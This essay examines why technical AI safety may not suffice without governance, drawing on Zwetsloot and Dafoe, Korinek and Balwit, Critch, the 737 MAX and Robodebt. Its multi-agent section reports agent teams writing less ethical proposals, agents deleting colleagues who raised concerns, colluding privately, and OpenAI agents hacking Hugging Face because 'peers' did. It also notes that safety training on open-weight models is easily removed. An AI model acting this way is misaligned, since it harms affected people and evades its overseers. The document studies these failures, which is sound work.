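# AI governance and the limits of technical safety research

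## What technical safety research covers and what it is said to miss

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the field that tries to prevent AI systems from doing harm. Much of its work is technical research into how to build systems that reliably do what the people behind them intend. The related field of AI governance deals with the laws, policies, norms and institutions around the technology. People in both fields disagree about how much technical work can achieve by itself. Critics argue that even a perfectly reliable system can do serious damage, depending on who uses it, on whom, and under what pressure. In *Governance*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, Martinet, Grey and Cizem call technical research necessary but add that "it alone is insufficient".

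### The terms

A model is a trained neural network, a very large set of numbers used to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A system is the model plus whatever makes it usable, such as standing instructions, software tools, filters and an interface. The developer builds the model, the deployer puts it to use, and the user types the request. The developer and deployer are often separate organisations, as when a hospital buys a diagnostic assistant that runs on another company's model. "Operator" means whoever directs the system in a given case, which can be any of the three. The three may want different things from the system.

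An aligned system does what some specified person or group intends. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, define alignment in the usual narrow sense, in which a system tries to do what its designers or users want. Others define it more broadly. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find three ideals in the machine-learning literature. "Task reliability" means that a system carries out what its developers want. "Social judiciousness" means that a system, in the setting where people actually use it, does not create or worsen bad trends in society. "Takeover avoidance" means that a very capable future system would not pursue goals that bring it into conflict with human control. If alignment means social judiciousness, an aligned system by definition does not worsen society. The claim that aligned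 systems can still worsen society therefore makes sense only if alignment is defined narrowly, as doing what a specified party intends.

Technical safety research has several branches, all of which aim to make AI systems reliably behave as intended. Alignment training shapes behaviour through feedback. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Robustness research tries to keep systems from failing badly when they meet errors, new circumstances or hostile inputs. Interpretability research examines a network's internal activity to find out what information it carries and how it produces behaviour. Evaluation tests models for dangerous abilities and unwanted conduct, although tests can reveal capabilities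 but cannot prove that a model has no others. Control research designs monitoring and restrictions that should hold even if the model is untrustworthy. A system is technically safe if it reliably does what its developer or operator intends, whether or not that intention is good.

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, Maas's review of the field's vocabulary, broadly defines AI governance as the study and shaping of the local and global governance systems that affect how people research, develop, deploy and use AI. These systems include norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions. The definition also includes a goal, to "help the world choose the role of advanced AI systems in its future" and to manage the transition. Governance in this sense is wider than regulation, since it includes a company's internal rule about when to release a model as well as an international treaty.

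### Accidents, misuse and structure

Until the late 2010s, analysts mostly sorted the risks of AI into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this left out a great deal. They define an accident as harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and hits something. Misuse is harm from people who use a system unethically. The clearest cases are malicious, such as faking a politician's voice to disrupt an election. Both categories focus on the last step in the causal chain, the faulty system or the bad actor. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives change the technology.

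Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear deterrence, which rests on each state's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI became good enough at analyzing sensor data for one state to track another's submarines and missiles, the exposed state would have a reason to fire early in a crisis, before it lost the means to do so. This would be true even if its leaders wanted only to defend themselves. A war could start that way with every AI system working properly and no AI on the battlefield. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible the scenario is. Their test for a structural problem, which is more useful than the example, is whether replacing one careless engineer or one malicious user with a better person would lower the risk. If the risk would stay about the same, the problem lies in the situation.

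The test also changes how we see some apparent accidents. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe grant that more and better engineers might have helped, but argue that technical investment was "not sufficient" while the pressure stayed in place.

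Readers soon began to treat "structural risk" as a third category alongside accidents and misuse. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, corrects this by explaining that structure is mainly a way of looking at any risk, including accidents and misuse. The Uber crash involved some incompetence and some bad incentives. A flood of machine-written misinformation involves malice, but also the professional rewards that led researchers to publish the models. "What share of AI risk is structural?" is therefore a poor question, because structural risk can't be measured separately from the others. It is more sensible to ask how much a change of incentives would reduce a given risk, compared with other measures. Separate categories are still in use, however. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides risks by cause into misuse,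 misalignment and systemic risks, and lists concentrated power and races between developers as systemic. These categories are useful for organizing a discussion, but not for calculating how much each cause contributes to the total risk.

The machine-learning researcher David Krueger (2023) makes a harsher complaint in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparable). He objects that both words are misleading. "Accident" suggests an unforeseeable mishap and excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain, though almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He thinks most existential risk from AI comes from ordinary selfishness, with people accepting some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves, and he compares it to climate change. The law distinguishes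 several degrees of culpability between intent and accident. A slide that he reproduces sets out such grades, and a commenter on the *Clarifications* post lists a scale that runs from intent through oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness and negligence to accident.

Several researchers disagreed in the comments under Krueger's post. Rohin Shah observed that people do blame companies for accidents, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes, and that "structural" is the word that sounds as if no one was at fault. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep the distinction between an AI that kills people against the wishes of those who switched it on and an AI that kills people because they wanted it to. He said newcomers keep assuming the latter. Some of this disagreement is about connotations. But Byrnes also agreed that accident and misuse make a bad dichotomy, and he gave an example that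 fits neither. Two countries at war each direct an AI to win, both systems do as they are told, and the crossfire wipes out humanity. It is sensible to separate two questions: whether the system did what its operator intended, and how culpable the people around it were. Technical safety research bears mainly on the first.

### Aligned with whom?

The economist Anton Korinek and his co-author Avital Balwit use welfare economics to describe the same gap in *Aligned with Whom?* (2022). They call a system directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on anyone else, and socially aligned when its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. The difference between the two comes from externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who had no part in the decision.

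Korinek and Balwit illustrate the difference between direct and social alignment with two invented developers. Ted builds a program to screen job applications and removes race from the training data to avoid racial bias. The program picks up substitutes such as names, addresses and schools, so its decisions are still biased. Ted did not get what he wanted, so direct alignment failed. Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise the time people spend on a social network. He learns that it sharply increases political polarisation and carries on. The model did what he built it to do, so the failure is one of social alignment. In a variant of the story, Mark is dismayed by the polarisation, and Korinek and Balwit then count the same model, with the same effects, as a failure of direct alignment. The two versions differ only in what Mark wants, which no one could discover by inspecting the model.

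Let *x* be what the system does and *u*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) the resulting welfare of person *i*. A directly aligned system picks the *x* that its operator likes best. On the simplest (utilitarian) standard, a socially aligned system picks the *x* that maximises everyone's total welfare, *u*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + … + *u*<sub>n</sub>(*x*). An operator who cared about each person equally would also choose this *x*, but one who cares mainly about revenue often will not. A socially aligned system can still have externalities, such as displacing some jobs, if society would choose it after weighing the gains against the losses.

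Engineers cannot simply train systems on society's preferences, because those preferences may not form a consistent ranking. Majorities may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which leaves no best option. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining individual preferences, short of dictatorship, avoids such problems in general. Korinek and Balwit therefore use a partial ordering, which ranks only the choices on which people broadly agree, and a system is socially misaligned when it goes against that ranking. Governance has to settle the remaining choices legitimately. Technical work is still needed, because Korinek and Balwit also want some norms to apply directly to AI systems. They note that it is easier to check a lending algorithm for bias than a loan officer. But an operator has every reason to solve direct alignment for his own benefit, and may have no reason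 to care about social alignment.

### The argument in four steps

Put together, the case against relying on technical safety research alone runs as follows.

1. Technical safety research, when it succeeds, makes a system do what its operator intends.
2. The harm a system does also depends on who directs it, for what purpose, and under which incentives and rules.
3. Better technical safety leaves these unchanged.
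4. So a technically safe system can still do serious harm.

Step one is close to a definition, though system safety engineers and the AI researcher Andrew Critch doubt that "safe" can describe a model apart from its use. Step two is easiest to see with misuse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses a user's effective capability as a function of the user's own capability, the AI's capability, and any outside access the user has. The function is schematic, and the paper does not assume that AI always helps. But the user supplies the goal, and if that goal is harmful, following instructions correctly cannot prevent the harm.

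Step three is the weak step in the argument. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and being harmless includes refusing dangerous requests even when the user insists. This is technical work, and it does limit what a malicious user can do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that the limits are unreliable. Users keep finding prompts that get around them, and a small amount of further training can remove them, which anyone can do once a developer publishes the model's parameters. I think a better reply is that a refusal policy constrains the user on behalf of the developer and leaves the developer as free as before. One could try to close this gap too, by aligning the system with everyone who has moral standing. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that this would defeat any purely conceptual proof that alignment invites misuse, but they point out that every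 group has strong incentives to align a powerful system with itself. Step three is therefore too strong as it stands, but the argument can rely on the weaker claim that technical success does not by itself put the right people in charge or give them the right incentives.

Step two covers four sources of harm. First, an organisation can deploy a system that meets its specification for a use, or in a setting, where it hurts people. Second, as Korinek and Balwit point out, AI makes it cheap to watch whole populations, whereas the cost of labour once confined governments to a few high-value targets. Third, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a structured survey of 272 experts, describes a risk that power and resources may gather with those who own or have access to powerful systems. Fourth, developers or states that race for advantage become more likely to release systems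 that are unsafe and prone to error. Rules could in principle deal with all of these, but they tend to lag behind the technology, a difficulty known as the pacing problem.

### Insufficiency, backfire, priority

People who say that technical safety "is not enough" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one provides little support for the others.

The insufficiency claim, which is the conclusion of the argument above, is that even a technically safe system can do serious harm. Because the claim is only that such harm is possible, a few well-documented cases would establish it. Each case would have to show that the system worked as its operator intended and that serious harm followed anyway. Biased or broken systems would not count as evidence, since better engineering might have fixed them. Single cases would not show how often such harm happens or how large it gets.

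The backfire claim is that progress in technical safety can make some risks worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue for it in the case of AI that outperforms humans at practically all intellectual work. They argue that a would-be dictator cannot carry out a long plan with a system that doesn't follow his orders, so alignment makes the system usable for him. They add that training a model to be helpful and honest makes it more likely to provide dangerous information, though training it to be harmless counteracts this. They also quote the developers of constitutional AI, who acknowledged that their method, which replaces human feedback with feedback from a model, makes "pernicious systems" easier to train.

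Testing this causal claim requires comparing what malicious people achieve with two equally capable models, one better aligned than the other. The studies on biological weapons that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite instead measure what access to a model adds, which does not separate the effect of alignment from that of raw capability. Two studies from 2024 found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans between groups with only the internet and groups that also had a language model, while company documents from 2025 suggested that models gave more useful help. It is also unclear whether alignment raises or lowers risk overall, because the same techniques may lower the risk that a system escapes human control. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a tradeoff that varies by technique, and they leave room for kinds of alignment that reduce one danger without increasing the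 other.

The priority claim is that effort and money should shift from technical safety research to governance. The insufficiency of technical research does not establish this, because governance is insufficient too. A law that requires reliable systems achieves little if nobody knows how to build or test one. The argument that technical research backfires supports the shift only if the research adds more risk than it prevents. Supporting the priority claim would require an estimate of how much harm the next researcher or the next million dollars would avert in each field, given how many people already work there and how likely they are to succeed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe make a more modest proposal. They want historians and social scientists to join the engineers, and they expect the newcomers to need the engineers' help.

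## Whether safety is a property of the model or of its use

The idea that harm depends on a system's use as well as its design is older than modern AI. Engineers who used software to control aircraft had to work out how it could contribute to fatal accidents even when it had no bugs. Practitioners in their field, system safety, treat safety as a property of machines, operators and institutions together, and doubt that anyone can establish it by examining one component.

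### Correct software, unsafe aircraft

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, applies to AI the lessons of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety. Leveson holds that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. An unreliable part may do no harm if something else catches its errors, and a reliable part can be consistently dangerous if its specification requires dangerous behavior. She traced nearly all the serious software accidents of the preceding twenty years to "requirements flaws, not coding errors".

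System safety engineers start from hazards, which are states of the whole system that lead to an accident under worst-case outside conditions. They turn each hazard into a constraint and make someone, such as a designer, operator or regulator, responsible for enforcing it. The person or software controlling the process needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to act, feedback about what is happening, and an accurate model of the process. Accidents often happen when that model no longer matches the actual process.

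Dobbe's example is a Tesla that crashed in Florida in 2016 while its Autopilot was on. The car did not brake for a truck crossing the highway, and the driver died. US investigators found that the automated control system "was not designed to, and could not," identify the truck. They also found that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long stretches. Better vision software would have been one remedy, but Tesla could also have limited Autopilot to situations where its blind spots could not kill anyone.

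The Boeing 737 MAX is a more complicated case. Boeing wanted to compete cheaply with the Airbus A320neo, so it fitted larger engines to its existing 737. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing 737 MAX* (2024) explains that a redesign was expected to bring simpler regulatory approval, a quicker launch and less pilot training than a new aircraft. The engines had to sit further forward to clear the ground. According to the Safety-Critical Systems Club, wind-tunnel tests showed that the plane tended to pitch up at high angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), which broke federal rules on how the controls must respond. Boeing found no effective aerodynamic fix, so it added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose down.

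The consultancy Risktec points out in *The price of (single point) failure* that MCAS read only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after a sensor failed and MCAS responded to the false reading by forcing the nose down, as its specification required. In *Correctness by Construction* (2020), an exchange on a system safety mailing list, the software engineer Dewi Daniels wrote that there was no evidence that MCAS had violated its requirements. The requirements themselves were unsafe. Boeing's engineers seem to have considered only a single activation, not repeated activations that would leave the stabilizer fully nose-down. In the same exchange, Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University cited a congressional report which found that Boeing had changed the conditions for activation without redoing its hazard analysis or telling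 the regulator. The flight manual did not mention MCAS, and pilots did not know it existed before the first crash. *Integrating Swiss Cheese and STAMP Model* (David, Momoh and colleagues, 2026) lists inadequate pilot training as a cause alongside the single sensor.

Dobbe describes the failure loosely, writing that something went wrong with a "calibration algorithm". The details limit what we can conclude from the case. A part did break, so this was not an accident in which every component worked. The MCAS software met its specification, but Boeing did not intend it to fly aircraft into the ground. Alignment researchers call this misspecification and would say that closing such gaps is their job. The crashes do show that checking the code against the specification could not have revealed the danger. Comparing the two sensors would have been a technical repair, but someone had to consider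 the sensor, the stabilizer, the pilots and the approval process together to see the need for it.

### The context a model cannot see

The developer of a general-purpose language model, unlike Boeing with MCAS, does not know what people will use it for, so complete safety requirements are very hard to write. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor build on this problem in their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that, with a few exceptions, a safety question about a model has no answer until someone specifies where and how people will use it.

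Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. In their own small tests, they found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But the text of such an email is ordinary. It may mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the attacker does not need to show the model, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

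This is a stronger objection than the familiar one that users find ways around a model's refusals. Developers might one day prevent that, but here the attacker doesn't need to break any rule. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about disinformation, citing research which found that true but misleading material on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false material did. Someone could ask a perfectly truthful model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards.

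Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the points where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses stop phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. A company that runs its own model can also review accounts after the fact, which is easier than judging one request at a time because an account may contain hundreds of queries. They argue that any model can be misused, so testers should spend less time checking for this and more time finding out what new attacks a model makes possible.

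The essay is mainly about misuse and says that its argument applies less strongly to bias, accidents and other failures. The argument also fits chatbots better than agents. A chatbot that writes one phishing email has almost no information about the attack, but an agent that picks the victims, builds the fake login page and sends the messages has most of it and could in principle refuse. An attacker can respond by splitting the work into separate requests. The computer scientist Gerrit Großmann describes such a case in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026). A small hacking group meets a target that runs on unfamiliar software and asks a model to explain the architecture, interpret some logs and adapt existing code. Each request is permissible, but together the answers may allow the group to carry out an attack that it would otherwise have abandoned.

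### Critch's two myths and the meaning of alignment

The AI researcher Andrew Critch extends the argument from models to research. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), he addresses technical researchers who hope to find a field that is certain to help humanity, so that they don't have to think about corporate ethics or geopolitics. He says no such field exists and argues against two beliefs that he calls myths.

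Critch argues that people can misuse any advance in technical safety or alignment, so it is a myth that these advances help humanity whatever state humanity is in. An obedient AI will help its user write code for an unsafe AI, and a truthful one will answer the questions of someone trying to build it. Interpretability tools help developers see what they are building, which speeds up their work and may intensify a race between them.

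The second myth is that technical research can be sorted into safety work, which protects humanity, and capabilities work, which brings powerful AI closer. Critch has three objections:

- Safety and alignment advances almost always bring powerful AI closer, since a company that can make a system do what people want will use that ability at once to ship products and build internal tools.
- By the reasoning against the first myth, some safety advances make humanity less safe.
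- Faster progress is sometimes safer. If the world piles up computing power for years before anyone invents advanced AI, the new system could suddenly draw on all of it.

Critch supports these claims by describing mechanisms and drawing on some fifteen years of discussing existential risk, but he doesn't count cases, so the claim that alignment advances "almost always" speed things up is hard to check. His third objection also weakens the first, because if speed can be good, showing that alignment research adds speed doesn't show that it does harm. The basic point, that an alignment result is information whose effects depend on who gets it, needs much less support.

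A commenter under Critch's post objected that the dispute depends on how alignment is defined. If an AI does exactly what its user wants and the result is a catastrophe, the commenter would say that "we successfully aligned AI and things went wrong anyway", but under a different definition this would count as a failure to align. The commenter also disputed that work on obedience needs a social model, arguing that if badly specified goals are a much larger danger than bad masters, such work helps on average, even when nobody knows who will use it.

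Another commenter wanted to avoid the problem by aligning AI directly with human flourishing instead of with its user. Like social judiciousness, this is a broad definition of alignment, and it rules out by definition the claim that alignment is not enough. Critch agreed with the goal but answered that nobody can check whether a piece of technical research serves human flourishing without a model of how individuals, businesses and governments will use it. Under the broad definition, the social question becomes part of alignment and still has to be answered.

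Großmann identifies another problem with defining misalignment by outcomes. If any harmful result counts as evidence of misalignment, then misalignment explains every failure and nobody can test for it beforehand. Intentions make this worse, because people can always say afterwards that they never intended the harm. Großmann imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. As far as anyone could tell at the time, it did what its makers wanted. If transformers eventually cause severe harm, a definition based on outcomes would make that AI misaligned in retrospect, and it is unclear how many years must pass before anyone can decide. Negligence law avoids this problem by judging an action on what people could have known when they took it. Großmann wants alignment judged in the same way, against a target set in advance.

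A broad target can pass that test if it is specific enough. A developer could commit beforehand to keeping some measure of political polarisation below a certain level, and auditors could check whether it did. But choosing the measure and the level is a political decision, and engineers have no special authority to make it.

The narrow definition keeps alignment testable and clarifies what else safety requires. In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, Casper writes that alignment with operators would be sufficient if systemic effects caused no catastrophe and the people in control were reliably benevolent and responsible. He compares AI with nuclear technology, which reliably produces energy or destroys cities as its users wish, but remains dangerous for institutional reasons. No test of a model could show that either of the two conditions holds.

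### Aligned parts, harmful wholes

Even if every operator were decent, a group of AI systems might be unsafe although each system is safe on its own. A property composes if a whole must have it whenever all its parts do. Quietness does not compose, because a room full of quiet talkers can be loud. Großmann claims that alignment does not compose either. He argues that if testing a model is supposed to justify deploying it, the result must still hold when the model interacts with other aligned systems. If researchers need a separate test for groups of agents, the guarantee for a single model does not extend to the group. The same problem arises again when those groups interact with people, companies and governments.

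Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. Most of them work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they mainly tested. They gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model, so that differences would come from the organisation, not the model.

In ten of the 12 tasks, an AI consultancy wrote a proposal for a business client. Shen and colleagues based these tasks on enforcement actions by ten US federal agencies, so each offered a profitable course of action that a regulator had alleged to be unlawful. One client, for instance, wanted to increase a regional bank's profits; the lender Countrywide Financial had increased its own through discriminatory lending. The consultancy's agents had roles such as research director or web-search intern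 and emailed each other. Another model graded the proposals for business value and for adherence to the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. In the remaining two tasks, a team of programmers built working software. One program recommended news articles from a set in which false stories drew more views. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. In these two tasks, the ethical measures were the share of misinformation recommended and the share of sepsis cases missed.

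Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. Part of the ethics gap came from refusals, since a single agent that declined the job got a perfect ethics score. Across the consulting tasks, the single agent's ethics score was 2.92 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7, and still 2.27 points higher after Shen and colleagues removed all refusals. Human raters, who were crowdworkers rather than ethicists, judged 74 proposals without knowing their source and also preferred the single agents, at 0.72 against 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

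The transcripts suggest how this happened. A manager divided the job into pieces, and any constraint it left out of a piece tended to disappear. Agents that saw the whole proposal raised ethical concerns, but those with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, did not. Some agents ignored emails raising concerns and then removed the senders from their contact lists. One programmer agent proposed evaluating the news recommender in a way that maximised misinformation, and another approved the proposal despite having written a more balanced algorithm itself. Adding simple reviews did not eliminate the gap.

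Shen and colleagues got different results when they repeated the experiment with a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. They used a regression to test whether the newer model was more cautious everywhere or specifically reduced the difference between teams and single agents. The table gives the team's score minus the single agent's, with all scores between 0 and 1.

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
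|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

The gap almost vanished in the consultancy and sepsis tasks, along with most of the teams' business advantage. In the news task, the newer model made single agents and teams more careful by the same amount, so the gap stayed. Shen and colleagues also found a large gap for Claude Sonnet 4, but no general gap for two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both as a single agent and in teams, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format.

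Großmann reports the gap but not that it nearly disappeared, which matters for his argument. Training individual models better can apparently improve a team's behaviour, though not reliably. The evidence supports testing teams separately from individual models. It does not show that technical research on single models is useless for teams, or that misbehaviour in teams has no technical fix.

Großmann cites three other studies more briefly. De Marzo and colleagues found that conformity can push a population of agents towards the opposite of each agent's default position. In experiments by Nakamura and colleagues, agents with a shared cooperative goal sometimes used private messages to pursue conflicting aims, although talk of collusion did not always lead to collusion. Bajaj and colleagues substantially changed a group's decisions by changing the order in which its agents interacted. Großmann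 concedes that the four studies use different notions of alignment and that none of them shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they met. This caveat matters because single agents fell well short of a perfect score in Shen and colleagues' human ratings, so their teams may have magnified existing flaws.

The same difficulty affects the most dramatic recent case, in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026. One agent explained its actions with "task impossible, peers doing it". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, called this a misalignment incident because the agents recognised that the attack was unintended and carried on. The case shows agents using each other's misconduct as an excuse, which is different from individually good agents behaving badly as a group.

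When operators are in conflict, no experiment is needed to show that AIs can each be aligned with their own operator without being aligned as a group. Steven Byrnes gives the example of two warring countries with obedient AIs. The experiments address the harder question of what happens when all the agents share a goal, and their evidence is suggestive and depends on the model.

### What does sit in the model

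The properties of a model still matter. A law teacher commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay thought its title overstated the case. People can misuse planes and drugs too, yet governments regulate the properties of both in great detail so that they are safe in ordinary use. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe likewise argues that some interventions belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that blanket rules either way are unhelpful.

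A lack of dangerous capabilities is the best example of safety as a property of the model. A model that knows too little biology to help anyone make a pathogen is safe in that respect wherever people use it, unless someone adds the missing knowledge. A model with that knowledge may still do no harm if its users are trustworthy, or if they lack the laboratory, materials and skill that Narayanan and Kapoor identify as the hard parts of making a bioweapon. Testing for capabilities can therefore rule out some dangers in every setting, but it cannot measure how bad the remaining ones are.

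Refusals are also partly a property of the model, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept some of them. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model needs no context to refuse to generate them. They also listed sexual images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model cannot verify consent. They added that many developers refuse to generate any nudity, and that this is a worthwhile tradeoff. Whether a refusal works therefore depends on how much users lose when the whole category is refused. Most users lose little without nude images, but a model that won't write emails is of little use to anyone. Biology is a harder case because a ban broad enough to stop every bioterrorist would also stop medical research.

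Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can no longer monitor or suspend accounts, so any remaining protection has to be in the model itself. A missing capability is much better protection than a refusal because it is harder to undo. Großmann cites work by Dev and colleagues, who found that removing the safety training from such open-weight models was relatively easy compared with increasing their underlying biological capabilities.

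What a model can do is a fact about the model, whether or not anyone has tested it, but people and institutions outside the model have to decide which capabilities are acceptable, who may have access to them and which defences must be ready first. A comment on the forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* makes a similar distinction about a metal rod that would meet a safety standard for cars. The rod is just as strong if nobody has written the standard, but it would be foolish to fit it to a car without a standard. This distinction is more useful than Dobbe's claim, in an opinion piece for AlgoSoc, that a "safe frontier model" is an oxymoron. His claim goes too far, because the phrase would be an oxymoron only if "safe" had to mean safe in every respect and every setting.

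## Harm from systems deployed as intended

A well-aligned model can still do harm inside an institution with weak oversight or conflicting incentives, as Terren (2025) argues in *Beyond Safe Models*. Only real cases can show whether this happens in practice, and many of the commonly cited ones involve systems that broke. Those cases are not evidence that technical safety research is insufficient, so each case has to be checked for whether the system failed or did what its operator had specified. This is hard to judge because a system can follow its rule exactly and still defeat its operator's stated purpose, as the 737 MAX's software did.

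### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, soon nicknamed Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid, some dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme was simple automation and needed no machine learning. As The Daily Aus explains in *‘Crude and cruel’*, the program compared the fortnightly income people had reported while on benefits with the annual income on their tax returns. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the scheme issued a debt notice without any human check.

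The comparison needed fortnightly figures, but a tax return gives only a yearly total. The scheme relied on "income averaging", dividing the year's income by 26 and treating the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight.

In a simplified example, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. A woman is out of work for the first half of the tax year, correctly reports no income, and receives $500 in each of 13 fortnights. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and leaves the benefit. The program averages her $26,000 income over the whole year, which gives $1,000 a fortnight. Someone earning that much would be entitled to only $100, so the program calculates an overpayment of $400 for each of the 13 fortnights and bills her for $5,200 that she does not owe.

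The same calculation is correct for someone who earns a steady $1,000 all year. An expert who reported to the inquiry into the scheme explained in The Conversation that averaging assumed stable earnings, which many people without standard full-time hours do not have. Students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. The rule was therefore least reliable for people with irregular incomes, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

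According to Mortgage Business, the Robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government collected more than $750 million from 381,000 of them. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a political statement by the government that set up the inquiry, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000 but gives no method. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement in 2020.

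The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that the scheme's use of averaging did not produce accurate results or comply with the law on calculating income. Commissioner Catherine Holmes called the method "patently unreliable" in a preface that the Tasmanian Times reprinted in *Report* (2023). She wrote that she had expected to learn how such a method got into a government scheme, but was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public. Witnesses described officials who ignored advice that the scheme might be illegal. Mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices also gave evidence, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

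Robodebt's false debts came from income averaging, which was part of the scheme's design rather than a software fault. A tester who compared the code with its specification would have found nothing wrong, and no improvement to the software could have recovered fortnightly earnings from an annual total. That required other evidence, such as payslips, which somebody had to decide to collect. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, notes that heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016, and the government continued the scheme for three more years. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal also repeatedly ruled against averaging in individual cases while the scheme was running. Because officials kept the rule in force despite the criticism and the rulings, they cannot easily call its results unintended.

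Robodebt meets the standard for the insufficiency claim about as well as any real case can. It is less informative about advanced AI. A capable language model in the program's place might have pointed out the error, but people had already given the department that advice.

### Patrols that follow their own records

Robodebt's rule produced the same error every time it ran, whereas a system that learns from the results of its own decisions can become less accurate over time.

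Suppose two districts have equal crime, but police records show 11 offences in the first and 10 in the second. Every day the department sends its only patrol to the district with more recorded offences, and the patrol finds and records one. After the first day the records show 12 and 10, so the patrol returns to the first district. After 100 days they show 111 and 10. Although every entry is true, anyone looking at the records would conclude that the first district has about eleven times as much crime as the second.

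Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model a police department that picks a district to patrol at random each day, with odds in proportion to the district's recorded offences. They represent this as an urn with red balls for district A and black balls for district B. Drawing a red ball sends the officer to A, where he finds a crime with probability λ<sub>A</sub>, the true crime rate there. If he finds one, the ball goes back with another red one. The goal is for each district's share of the police to match its share of the crime.

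If the two crime rates are equal, the share of red balls settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. For an urn that starts with 11 red and 10 black balls, this share averages 52 percent, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. This is a much milder imbalance than 111 to 10. Still, the department never learns that the districts have equal crime rates, and the imbalance that arose by chance in the early patrols persists.

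Unequal rates lead to the runaway result. If red balls make up a share *x* of the urn, the chance that the next new ball is red is

*x*λ<sub>A</sub> / (*x*λ<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *x*)λ<sub>B</sub>).

Whenever λ<sub>A</sub> is even slightly smaller than λ<sub>B</sub>, this is less than *x*, so A's share tends to shrink and A then gets fewer patrols. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, the crime rates are 10 and 11 percent. A has nearly half the crime, but in the long run all the patrols go to B with probability 1.

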